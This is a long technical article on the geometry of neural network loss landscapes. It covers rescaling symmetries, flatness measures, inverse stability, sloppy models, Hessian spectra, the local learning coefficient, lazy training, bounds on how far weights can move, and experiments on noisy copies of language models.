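The curvature of the loss can differ between weights that give the same predictions. Suppose a model computes v·ReLU(w·x), every input x is positive, the correct output is x, and the average of x² is 1. For positive w, the loss, defined as half the average squared error, is then ½(wv − 1)², which has minima at (w, v) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The largest curvature at a minimum is w² + v², which is 2 at the first and 100.01 at the second. The second minimum is therefore about 50 times sharper, although both give the same function and do equally well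 on new data. Dinh and colleagues proved that, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, any minimum with nonzero curvature has copies that compute the same function and have arbitrarily large curvature.

Another measure is the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. Within 0.1 of (1, 1), the loss rises to about 0.01. Within 0.1 of (10, 0.1), it rises to about 0.5, because v can fall to zero and switch the unit off. For the same reason, a certificate that covers all weight changes up to a fixed size has to allow for very different sets of functions for different copies.

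A third option is to measure the volume of the connected region where the loss stays low. Dinh and colleagues showed that this volume is infinite for every minimum at which neither layer is all zeros. Rescaling turns a small box of low-loss weights into another such box. If the two layers have different numbers of weights, the volume of these boxes can grow without limit. If the numbers are equal, the boxes all have the same volume, but infinitely many of them don't overlap.

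A change of units has a similar effect even in a model with no symmetries. When the lender starts recording income in thousands, the curvature along the income weight falls by a factor of a million.

Dinh and colleagues accept that, among the minima that ordinary training finds, the flatter ones tend to do better on new data. Training doesn't pick at random among weight settings that compute the same function, so this pattern can be real. They argue that flatness in raw weights can't explain it alone, because one can change the flatness without changing the function.

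### Measures that ignore rescaling

A natural approach is to define measures that have the same value for every rescaled copy of a network. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) was an early attempt to do this for flatness. To measure the distance between two networks, one can multiply the weights along each path from an input to an output and compare the products. Rescaling a unit multiplies one weight on each path through it by c and divides the next by c, so the products stay the same.

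The unit v·ReLU(w·x) has one path, with product w·v. This product is 1 when (w, v) is (1, 1) or (10, 0.1), and 1.21 when it is (1.1, 1.1). The path distance from (1, 1) is therefore 0 to (10, 0.1), which gives the same predictions, and 0.21 to (1.1, 1.1), which gives different ones. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) uses distances of this kind to bound how much the outputs of two networks can differ.

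To describe the network fully, one needs both the products and which paths are active on each input. The weights (−1, −1) also have a product of 1, but they give −ReLU(−x), which is zero for every positive input. Reordering the units still reorders the paths, so two copies of a network can be far apart in path distance until someone matches their units.

Path distance also doesn't depend on the data. The two-feature model has no hidden units, so its paths are its two weights. The move from (1, 1) to (6, −4) therefore has a path distance as large as its ordinary distance, even though it leaves every prediction on the data unchanged.

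### Do similar functions have similar weights?

Inverse stability means that whenever two networks compute nearly the same function, the first network's function can also be computed with weights close to the second's. Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019) study this property in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks*. The converse holds for standard networks, whose outputs on a bounded set of inputs change continuously with the weights. But Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018) proved in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* that inverse stability fails for essentially every activation function in practical use. They constructed networks whose outputs shrink to zero everywhere while their slopes become ever steeper. Steep slopes require large weights, so any weights that compute these functions end up far from the all-zero network's.

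Berner and colleagues give a version with two ReLU units:

k·ReLU(k·x₁) − k·ReLU(k·x₁ − x₂/k²).

With k = 100 and inputs between −1 and 1, the output stays within 0.01 of zero, so the network computes almost the same function as the all-zero network. But the output's slope is 10,000 in a strip about a millionth wide. At least one of the two units must contribute 5,000 or more of that slope, which requires a weight of at least √5,000, or about 71.

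Such a steep function is arguably not close to zero, so Berner and colleagues also required the slopes to be close, but inverse stability still failed. Suppose both hidden units compute ReLU(x₁), for a total of 2·ReLU(x₁), and the target is 2·ReLU(x₁) + 0.001·ReLU(x₂). The slopes differ by only 0.001. To match the target, one unit has to produce the entire 2·ReLU(x₁) term so that the other can respond to x₂ alone. This requires some weight to change by at least 1, however small the extra term is.

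A tiny change in predictions may also require a large change in weights when a unit has large incoming weights but an outgoing weight of zero, because the incoming weights may have to point in a new direction for the unit to contribute. Units whose incoming weights point in opposite directions can cause the same problem, since their effects can cancel.

Berner and colleagues proved that inverse stability holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases if one rules out these cases. Each unit's largest incoming and outgoing weights must be equal in size, which rescaling can always achieve. No two units may have incoming weights in the same direction. Finally, two of the incoming weights, the same two for every unit, must be positive, so that no two units point in opposite directions. There is then a copy with

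largest single change in weight ≤ 4 × √(largest difference in slope).

If the slopes differ by at most 0.01, some copy has every weight within 0.4. Getting every weight within 0.04 requires slopes that differ by at most 0.0001. Berner and colleagues left deeper networks as an open problem, and *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) still listed further results for deep ReLU networks as future work.

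The theorem also assumes that one knows the slopes everywhere, whereas a real comparison uses a finite set of inputs. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) shows that for any finite set of inputs between 0 and 1, there are two ReLU networks with three hidden units each that agree on all of them but differ elsewhere. Three units can produce a spike that fits between two neighbouring test inputs and is zero everywhere else. But if two networks agree on enough randomly chosen inputs, their predictions are very likely to be close on average.

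Grohs and Trödler (2026) obtained a stronger result for tanh networks in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*. They exclude networks in which some unit's incoming or outgoing weights are all zero, or in which two units in a layer have the same incoming weights and bias, up to sign. For the remaining networks, reordering units and flipping signs are the only symmetries, and a small move in any direction in weight space changes the output on some input. If the network has P weights, almost any 2P + 1 inputs are enough to detect such a move. Their proof also shows that the distance between two nearby sets of weights is at most a constant times the largest difference between their outputs on those inputs.

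This is compatible with the negative result of Petersen and colleagues, which also covers tanh. Their example compares networks whose weights grow without limit with the all-zero network, which Grohs and Trödler exclude.

However, the constant can be very large. If a single tanh unit has an outgoing weight of 0.001, doubling its incoming weight from 1 to 2 never changes the output by more than about 0.0003, so the weight moves over 3,000 times as far as the output. The predictions do change slightly, but few practical tests would detect it.

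## Why overparameterised models have flat directions

A symmetry preserves a network's output on every input, but most comparisons of predictions use a limited set of inputs. The weights can change in far more ways if only the predictions on that set have to stay the same, especially in an overparameterised model, which has more weights than it needs to fit its training data.

### Counting directions

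Suppose a model has d weights and produces n output numbers in total on some chosen inputs. The Jacobian J has one row for each of these outputs. A small weight change Δw leaves them all unchanged to first order when J Δw = 0, which is a set of n linear equations. Each equation removes at most one independent direction, so at least d − n flat directions remain. Equivalently, J has rank at most n, so the sensitivity matrix G for those inputs has at least d − n zero eigenvalues.

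The network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 79,510 weights. It produces 10,000 scores on 1,000 images, so at least 69,510 directions are flat on those images. Rescaling the hidden units accounts for only 100 of these directions, which stay flat however many images we add. Moving along the others generally changes the scores on other images, and each additional score we preserve can remove one of them.

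The count no longer guarantees a flat direction once the outputs outnumber the weights, which happens at 7,952 images for this network. A language model with 8 billion weights and a vocabulary of 128,000 text fragments scores every fragment at each position, so the guarantee ends after about 62,500 positions, a tiny part of its training text. Flat directions can still exist beyond that point if the equations are redundant. In the model with two equal features, every row of the Jacobian is a multiple of (1, 1), so even a million examples impose only one independent equation, and the direction (1, −1) stays flat.

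### Perfect fits form surfaces

The count covers only small steps. For longer ones, suppose the model is v·tanh(w·x) and the only training example has input 1 and correct output 0.5. The model fits this example perfectly when v = 0.5/tanh(w), which is a curve in the plane of possible weights. The points (w, v) = (1, 0.657) and (3, 0.502) both lie on it. They give the same output at x = 1, but at x = 0.1 they give 0.065 and 0.146. Adding a second example with input 0.1 and correct output 0.1 would reduce the curve to two points, about (1.94, 0.52) and (−1.94, −0.52), which differ only in sign.

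Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that for a model with d weights and a single output, the weights that fit n examples perfectly generally form a smooth surface of dimension d − n. Each example imposes one equation on the weights, and each equation normally lowers the dimension of the solution set by one. If the model has b outputs, the dimension is d − bn. The same reasoning applies to the weights that reproduce an existing model's outputs on n examples, whether or not those outputs are correct.

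The theorem requires the output to vary smoothly with the weights, which rules out ReLU networks unless one rounds off the corner at zero. The targets may also need a tiny adjustment. For example, if the target for v·tanh(w·x) at x = 1 is exactly 0, the weights that fit it perfectly form the two lines w = 0 and v = 0, which cross and so don't make a smooth curve. Any nonzero target avoids this problem.

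The surface can also be empty, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that a perfect fit exists. Cooper showed that one exists if the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples and the activation function is zero for negative inputs and increasing for positive ones. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) predicts that perfect fits also exist at much smaller widths, and says that most real networks are in this less well understood range.

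Extra units can create flat directions even with unlimited data. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) considers a ReLU network that learns to copy another with k hidden units. If the learner also has k units, its perfect solutions are isolated points, one for each ordering of the units. With more units it has infinitely many, because two units can share the work of one:

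ReLU(0.3z) + ReLU(0.7z) = ReLU(z),

and any other positive shares that add up to 1 work as well. These solutions agree on every input. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) describes how the solutions of networks wider than necessary join up into a larger set made of flat pieces.

### Measured spectra

Most measurements of curvature use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At a perfect fit under squared error, the Hessian is a multiple of G, and Cooper's result implies that it has n positive eigenvalues and d − n zero eigenvalues. Elsewhere, the Hessian also includes the second derivatives of the network, so some eigenvalues can be negative.

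*Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports the spectrum of a classifier with ten classes. The eight largest eigenvalues range from 828.6 down to 20.5, while the median of the rest is 0.0134. At a minimum of the loss, a step along a typical direction would have to be about 250 times as long as one along the stiffest direction to raise the loss equally. The count of eight is close to the nine expected from an earlier prediction, which was one fewer large eigenvalue than the number of classes, based on the directions that separate the classes' average gradients. The small eigenvalues are hard to measure individually. The tenth estimate was −1.1, about 80 times the median in magnitude, which the paper attributes to sampling noise.

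The eigenvalues don't always divide sharply into a few large ones and a bulk near zero. According to *Spectral Asymptotics of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2026), Tang and colleagues found in 2025 that the k-th largest eigenvalue falls roughly as a power of k, in both image classifiers and language models. If it falls as 1/k, for example, the thousandth eigenvalue is 0.1% of the largest.

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated curvature in much larger models by moving the weights slightly in opposite directions and comparing the gradients. In Pythia language models with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights, a few eigenvalues were well separated from the rest. Using 30 times as much data barely changed the smaller model's spectrum. But when the weight change was ten times too small or too large, that model's spectrum looked like that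 of a random matrix, with no clear outliers.

They also estimated a spectrum for OpenAI's 120-billion-weight open model, using text from Wikipedia. The spectrum had large negative eigenvalues, so the model was not at a minimum of the loss on that text. The estimate came from only ten iterations of the algorithm, so I would treat it as rough.

Another of their tests is relevant to methods such as KFAC that treat each layer separately. When they multiplied the Hessian of a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights by a random direction, ignoring the interactions between layers gave a relative error of 94 percent. They used the full Hessian, so the error for G alone could be smaller. But a layer-by-layer approximation will still miss directions that are flat because changes in different layers cancel.

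Researchers have not agreed on an explanation for the shape of these spectra. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, traces the shape to a nearby, more symmetric version of the problem, obtained, for example, by changing the architecture or the data. In that version, many eigenvalues are exactly equal or exactly zero, and returning to the real problem splits them into clusters and outliers. An older explanation starts from the data.

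### Sloppy models and correlated inputs

Researchers in systems biology found the same pattern in models of chemical reactions inside cells. They call a model sloppy if its predictions depend strongly on a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all on most others, with sensitivities spread over many orders of magnitude. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007) explains that such models are still useful because the data can constrain the predictions tightly even when the individual parameters remain very uncertain.

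One of its examples is a sum of 48 decaying exponentials with adjustable decay rates. Two terms are enough to show the effect. With rates of 1 and 1.1, the sum at time 1 is 0.701. Raising both rates by 0.1 lowers the sum by 0.067. Raising the larger rate by 0.1 and lowering the smaller by 0.1 moves the parameters just as far but changes the sum by only 0.007, because the two curves are so similar that the change in one nearly cancels the change in the other. Fitting a plane to data isn't sloppy in the paper's example, where all the eigenvalues are of similar size.

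A plane can become sloppy if its inputs are correlated. For a model that is linear in its inputs, G is the matrix of average products of the features. With two features that each have an average square of 1 and a correlation of 0.99,

G = [1, 0.99; 0.99, 1],

which has eigenvalues 1.99 and 0.01. A step of length 1 changes the output by about 1.41 along (1, 1) and by 0.1 along (1, −1). At a correlation of 1, the features are equal and the direction (1, −1) becomes exactly flat.

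Real inputs have many such correlations. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph, for instance, are usually similar. In *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) found that the eigenvalues of the input correlation matrix cover a huge range for photographs, text and recordings of birds. The eigenvalues are spaced almost evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each is roughly a fixed fraction of the one before. If that fraction is 0.61, the twentieth eigenvalue is about 12,000 times smaller than the first.

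This kind of flatness can occur even when a model has fewer weights than data points. *Cause and Cure of Sloppiness in Ordinary Differential Equation Models* (2014) simulated sensitivity tables for 30 parameters and 1,000 data points. Independent random entries gave a fairly narrow range of eigenvalues. As the simulations added correlations like those between measurements taken close together in time, the eigenvalues spread over about six orders of magnitude.

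For deep networks, Mao and colleagues argue that the data must be responsible, because a large enough network can fit any labels, even random ones, and so isn't inflexible in the way a sum of exponentials is. They distinguish this effect from the exact zeros that symmetries produce. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) supports part of the argument by proving that when inputs with power-law correlations pass through a layer with random weights and a nonlinear activation function, the outputs keep the same exponent.

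Correlated inputs can't be the only cause of flat directions. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) found that networks' predictions stayed within a few dimensions during training even on synthetic inputs with almost no correlations, although predictions from different architectures and training settings separated more clearly than they did on correlated inputs.

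Eigenvalues also depend on the units of the weights, as with the lender's income feature, so a wide spectrum could be an artefact of those units. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) avoids this problem by measuring the widths of the set of predictions a model can produce, which don't change with the units of the weights. This set is long in a few directions and extremely thin in most others.

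### How few directions does fine-tuning need?

Researchers estimated how many directions mattered by restricting training, before anyone could measure the curvature of large models. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) trained networks in a random subspace. The training algorithm adjusts only k numbers, and a fixed random matrix turns them into changes to all the weights. The smallest k at which good solutions appear is the task's intrinsic dimension. If the solutions form a flat surface of dimension d − n, a random flat subspace of dimension k typically meets it only if k is at least n. A low intrinsic dimension therefore suggests a very high-dimensional surface of solutions.

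Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the idea to RoBERTa, an early language model. By adjusting only 200 numbers, they reached 90 percent of the performance of full fine-tuning on a paraphrase recognition test. Larger models tended to need fewer. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites a more extreme result from Morris and colleagues, that a model can learn mathematical reasoning tasks by changing only 13 parameters.

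These results show that a few well-chosen numbers can be enough to learn a task, but not that only a few directions affect the predictions, since 200 other random directions might also have worked.

Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, tested the idea on newer models. They hypothesised that the number of stiff directions in fine-tuning doesn't grow in proportion to the number of weights. For each setting, they made 240 copies of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, added random noise to all the weights of each copy, and scored every copy on the same 320 questions. They then calculated how much the best of N copies could be expected to improve on the original model. On school mathematics, science and common-sense questions, this improvement levelled off at about 30 to 40 copies for every model size. If improvement depended on a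 single direction, larger models should have needed more copies, because a random step in a larger model has a smaller share of its length in any one direction.

The evidence is indirect. The best of N draws normally levels off as N increases, so the informative result is that the curves didn't shift as the models grew. Liang and colleagues also used the same 320 questions to pick the best copy and to score it, so some of the improvement may be luck. In a separate estimate on 100 mathematics questions, curvature was concentrated in fewer directions in the larger models. They don't claim that larger models have fewer dimensions.

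Small errors along nearly flat directions can add up. Consider a simplified model of training that has 16 directions with curvature 1 and 112 with curvature 0.05. Training first makes rapid progress along the 16, while random errors slowly build up along the 112 and eventually lower the score. This build-up can be large. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) reports 15,000 units of irrelevant movement for each useful unit in this kind of fine-tuning.

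### Flatness that curvature can't measure

A zero eigenvalue of the Hessian means only that the loss has no quadratic term in that direction. Suppose moving a distance s raises the loss by s² in one direction, by s⁴ in a second, and not at all in a third. The Hessian gives zero curvature for both the second and third directions, but the third is flatter. If we allow the loss to rise by at most ε, we can move √ε in the first direction, the fourth root of ε in the second, and any distance in the third. Making ε 10,000 times smaller makes the allowed distance 100 times smaller in the first direction and 10 times smaller in the second, but leaves it unlimited in the third.

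The local learning coefficient (LLC), which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced, extends this to all the weights together. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks like

ε^LLC,

apart from a constant and sometimes a logarithmic factor. A model with d weights and ordinary quadratic curvature in every direction has an LLC of d/2. If the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each direction, a term that grows as s^β contributes 1/β. The three directions above therefore contribute ½, ¼ and 0. Unlike curvature, the LLC doesn't change when one rescales a ReLU unit.

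*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) explains that when the minima form a smooth surface and the loss rises quadratically in every direction off it, the local learning coefficient (LLC) is half the number of independent directions off the surface. If the surface consists of perfect fits to n outputs, the LLC is n/2, regardless of how many weights the model has. In the paper's toy network, moving to a solution that fixes the values of three more weights raises the LLC from 7 to 8.5.

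Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a large network, so researchers usually estimate the LLC by taking noisy training steps, with a penalty that keeps the weights near their trained values, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. A smaller rise means a lower LLC.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the LLC estimate while training a language model with 3 million weights. Plateaus in the LLC divided the run into five stages, most of which matched changes in what the model could do. The model first learned which fragments of text tend to follow each other, then learned common longer phrases, and then learned to continue patterns from earlier in the text.

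In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and rounded the weights to fewer and fewer values until the loss rose by 0.5. Models with a higher LLC needed more values, and the relationship was close to linear (R² of at least 0.98) over long ranges of training, although the fits left out some checkpoints. The LLC also rose during training, which suggests that later versions of a model tolerate less rounding. But plotting the required number of values against the training step gives similar curves, so the LLC may reflect little more than how long the model has trained.

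Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the true LLC of a large transformer is unknown and that estimates depend on the sampling method's settings. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the underlying theory is exact for Bayesian learning, which weighs every possible set of parameters by how well it explains the data. The theory doesn't directly cover gradient descent.

### Short moves in wide networks

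Extra weights can also make a short move more powerful. Suppose a model's output on some input is

f = (a₁w₁ + … + a_m w_m) / √m,

where each a is fixed at 1 or −1 and each weight starts at a random value of about 1 in size, equally likely to be positive or negative. Dividing by √m keeps the typical starting output near 1 for any m. Now move every weight by 1/√m, upwards if its a is 1 and downwards if its a is −1. Each move adds 1/m to the output, so together they raise it by 1.

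| Number of weights | Largest single change | Euclidean distance | Relative distance | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1% | 1 |

The effect depends on the changes adding up rather than cancelling out. If each weight moves by the same amount but randomly up or down, the output typically changes by only 1/√m, or 0.001 with a million weights.

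A network with one hidden layer of width m behaves similarly under this scaling. As m grows, training can change the network's predictions completely while the relative change in its weights shrinks as 1/√m. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) calls this lazy training, in which the model behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights. The paper attributes the effect to the scale of the output. Multiplying a model's output by 100 means that training needs to change the unscaled output only a hundredth as much to fit the same data. Almost any model can train this way if its output starts close to zero.

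A lazy model is nearly linear in its weights, so G hardly changes during training and the quadratic rule stays accurate even when the predictions change completely.

Lazy networks keep nearly the same internal signals throughout training, whereas networks that learn new features change them. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* gives the scaling that makes feature learning possible at any width. The spectral norms of each layer's weights and updates should be proportional to √(outputs/inputs), where outputs and inputs are the numbers of signals leaving and entering the layer. For a square hidden layer, this ratio is 1, so the spectral norm of the updates relative to that of the weights stays the same as the width m grows. Under lazy scaling, this relative change shrinks as 1/√m.

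Even when a network learns features, the relative Euclidean change in its weights can be tiny. A 10,000-by-10,000 layer of random weights with a typical size of 0.01 has a Euclidean length of 100 but a spectral size of about 2. A gradient step on a single example changes the layer by a rank-one matrix, for which the two measures are equal. A rank-one change of size 2 is therefore 2 percent of the layer's Euclidean length but about 100 percent of its spectral size.

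Overparameterisation thus allows long moves that leave the output unchanged as well as short moves that change it significantly, sometimes in the same model. In the example with a million weights, preserving the output on that input leaves 999,999 flat directions. Raising one weight by 100 and lowering another with the same a by 100 moves the weights a distance of 141 without changing the output. Moving each weight by 0.001 in whichever direction raises the output increases it by 1, over a distance of 1.

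## How far weights can move before predictions break

The quadratic rule assumes that the Jacobian stays roughly constant over the step. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) measured how soon this assumption fails in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion weights. They added random noise to every weight and recorded where the model's highest-scoring next token (a fragment of text) changed. A linear approximation, the original scores plus J Δw, reproduced 97.5 percent of these changes when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.00025, 89.7 percent at 0.001, and only 25.3 percent at 0.006.

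### Changes multiply from layer to layer

The bound that Bernstein and colleagues gave for a network that multiplies its input by two numbers extends directly to L numbers. If each number wₖ changes by Δwₖ, the relative change in the output is at most

(1 + |Δw₁|/|w₁|) × … × (1 + |Δw_L|/|w_L|) − 1.

If ten layers each change by 1 percent, the product gives 1.01¹⁰ − 1, or 10.5 percent, barely more than the sum of 10 percent. If 50 layers each change by 5 percent, the product gives 1.05⁵⁰ − 1, or 1,047 percent, while the sum is 250 percent.

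Real layers are matrices, which stretch some signals more than others. Suppose for now that the layers are square and have no activation functions. Write ‖W‖ for the spectral norm of a matrix, the most it can stretch any signal. Multiplying out the new network and subtracting the old one leaves only terms with a change in at least one layer, so for an input of length |x| the output moves by at most

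[(‖W₁‖ + ‖ΔW₁‖) × … × (‖W_L‖ + ‖ΔW_L‖) − ‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_L‖] · |x|.

The original output could be much shorter than ‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_L‖ · |x|, because the layers may stretch this particular input very little. If no layer's largest stretch is more than κ times its smallest, the original output is at least that product divided by κ^L. Dividing the two gives

relative change in output ≤ κ^L × [(1 + ‖ΔW₁‖/‖W₁‖) × … × (1 + ‖ΔW_L‖/‖W_L‖) − 1].

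The ratio κ is called the condition number. Bernstein and colleagues proved a version that allows activation functions and uses relative Euclidean distance, which adds another factor of κ per layer. If each activation function scales the length of any signal, and of any difference between signals, by a factor between α and β, the factor in front becomes (κ²β/α)^L.

This factor makes the theorem hard to use. With κ = 2 and α = β, the bound allows ten layers that each change by 1 percent to change the output by up to about 110,000 times its original size. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU, which can block a signal completely and so makes α zero. The weight changes must also have a condition number of at most κ, which excludes a gradient step on a single example because it leaves most signals unaffected.

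Bernstein and colleagues therefore drop the factor and treat the product as a model of how networks behave, which they call deep relative trust. It assumes that the relative change in each layer's gradient is at most the product over layers of (1 + relative change in the layer's weights), minus 1. To test it, they trained networks with 2 and 16 layers on handwritten digits, stopped at ten points during training, and moved every layer along its gradient by the same relative amount. The loss and gradient of the 16-layer network changed almost exponentially with the length of the move, while the 2-layer network was much more stable.

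Under this model, a step straight down the gradient is certain to reduce the loss if every layer's relative change is below 2^(1/L) − 1. The limit is 41 percent for 2 layers, 7.2 percent for 10 and 1.4 percent for 50.

### How loose a worst-case bound can be

A limit on the absolute change in output avoids dividing by an output that may be small. Isaev, Conrad and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration*, prove one for ReLU networks with weights and biases between −1 and 1 and inputs between 0 and 1. If no weight or bias changes by more than ε, the output changes by at most

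ε × (hidden layers + 1) × (inputs + 1) × (width of each hidden layer + 1, multiplied together).

For a network with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and ε = 0.005, the bound is

0.005 × 3 × 21 × 33 × 33 ≈ 343.

To guarantee that the output stays within 0.1, one would have to keep every change below about 0.0000015.

Some networks come close to this bound. If every weight and every input is 1 and every unit adds a bias of 1, the output is 21,536. Reducing each weight and bias by 0.005 lowers the output by 321, which is only 1.5 percent.

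A trained network's weights have mixed signs, so most of the signals cancel. If the weights are random, with the usual scaling that keeps signals about the same size from layer to layer, and the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the output is typically about 0.8. Moving every weight by 0.005, up or down at random, typically changes the output by about 0.03. If the directions are instead chosen so that every move pushes the output the same way, it changes by roughly 0.4. The bound of 343 is nearly a thousand times larger than even this worst-case change for such a network on a typical input.

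A loose bound is enough for Isaev and colleagues because they use it to count how many networks it takes to approximate every network of a given shape, and only the logarithm of that count affects their results. A lender needs a limit for one particular model, and interval certificates for counterfactual explanations are usually much tighter because they start from that model's actual weights.

### Spectral norms and optimisers

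The choice of norm can also make a bound looser. The spectral and Euclidean norms of the change in a layer's weights both limit the change in its output, but for an n-by-n matrix the Euclidean limit is up to √n times as high.

Two changes to a 1,000-by-1,000 layer can have the same Euclidean norm but very different effects on its output. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 in every entry has a Euclidean norm of 1 and a spectral norm of about 0.063. It changes the output by about 0.032 times the length of almost any input. A gradient step on a single example, also with a Euclidean norm of 1, has a spectral norm of 1. For the input that produced it, the step changes the output by the input's full length, which is about 32 times the effect of the noise. In both cases, the spectral norm is within a factor of two of the effect.

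The gap grows with depth. A random layer of this size has a Euclidean norm about 16 times its spectral norm, so the product of the norms of ten such layers is about a trillion times larger with Euclidean norms than with spectral norms.

Optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes, can control these quantities directly. Bernstein and colleagues' optimiser, Fromage, makes each layer's update a fixed fraction η of that layer's Euclidean size. Because of the rescaling symmetry that comes with batch normalisation, the gradient of a batch-normalised layer is at right angles to its weights, so each step makes them longer by a factor of √(1 + η²). At η = 0.01, 100,000 steps would make the weights about 150 times longer. Fromage prevents this growth by dividing the weights by the same factor after every step. In one of Bernstein and colleagues' tests of LARS, a similar optimiser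 without this correction, the weights grew until the numbers overflowed.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, controls the spectral norm of each weight update. A gradient matrix usually stretches a few directions far more than the rest. Muon keeps the directions but makes the stretches roughly equal, so stretches of 10, 1 and 0.1 all become about 1. It then multiplies the result by the learning rate, which therefore limits how much one step can change the layer's output for an input of a given length. A plain gradient step with the same spectral norm would change the output that much in only one direction.

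### Random noise and worst-case steps

Experiments confirm that random steps do far less damage than the worst steps of the same length. Raghavan, Li and Thomson (2020), in *Geometric algorithms for predicting resilience and recovering damage in neural networks*, tested this on VGG-11, an image classifier with 91 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. After random steps of Euclidean length 1, its accuracy stayed between 88 and 91 percent. After a step of about the same length along stiff directions, it fell to 13 percent, and the classifier labelled most images as automobiles.

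They also deleted units from the classifier, which kept its accuracy until about 60 percent of the units in a layer were gone, then failed abruptly. In a separate test, they adjusted the remaining weights as they deleted units, moving the network along a curved path chosen to keep its outputs nearly constant. Accuracy held up along this path but collapsed along the straight one.

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast in language models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Along random directions, scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety stayed almost constant up to some distance and then collapsed. They also searched for the direction that lowered the scores fastest, and along it the models had lost all these abilities by the shortest distance tested.

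One of the tests checks whether a model refuses harmful requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues concluded with 99 percent confidence that adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each weight leaves the score on this test unchanged in more than 90 percent of directions. Noise of this size moves 7 billion weights a Euclidean distance of more than 800.

These flat regions appear partly because the scoring only records whether an answer is acceptable. Scores based on the probabilities a model assigns to text changed smoothly with distance. Inside the flat regions, the noise often changed the wording of an answer but not its conclusion.

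### Are there better models nearby?

Chen and colleagues found that the flat regions grow with model size. *Neural Thickets* makes the stronger claim that large models are surrounded by versions that do better on particular tasks. It tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every weight. The table gives the share of 500 noisy copies that scored at least as well as the original. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and in Countdown the model must write an arithmetic expression that equals a target number.

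| Model size | Approximate Euclidean distance moved | Matched or beat the original on GSM8K | Matched or beat the original on Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 22 | 0% | 8% |
| 32 billion weights | 180 | 64% | 60% |

The noise harmed the larger model less, even though it moved the weights about eight times as far. However, a copy whose changes made no real difference would match or beat the original at least half the time by chance, so these shares may mainly show that the noise does less harm to larger models. The share of copies that beat the original by a set margin, such as 5 percent, also rose with model size, which is better evidence for the claim.

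The copies seemed to specialise. *Neural Thickets* ranked 500 copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. The larger the model, the less they agreed, and copies that did best on one task tended to do worse on others. Some of the disagreement could also be luck. If noise makes less difference to a larger model, chance has more influence on how its copies rank, so the rankings agree less.

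The effect of noise also depends on what a network has learned. In one experiment, a small network learned to predict how a curve continues. Before training, noise barely changed the shape of its predictions. Noise produced a wide variety of continuations when the network had been trained on many kinds of curve, but very little variety when it had been trained only on straight lines.

*Neural Thickets* turned these findings into a training method called RandOpt. It creates up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, keeps the 50 that score best on 200 examples, and has them vote on each answer. With the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, the vote got 86.7 percent of GSM8K questions right. The vote corrected the original model's wrong answer on 12.3 percent of the questions. On another 19.0 percent, the original model's answer was already right, and the vote only put it in a format that the checker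 accepted. Formatting therefore accounts for about 60 percent of the improvement.

Dufour and colleagues reproduced the gains but questioned the explanation. On Countdown, adding noise to all of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's weights, followed by selection and voting, raised accuracy from 66.6 to 90.8 percent. Adding noise to one component of the model's first block produced at least 85 percent of that gain, whichever component they chose.

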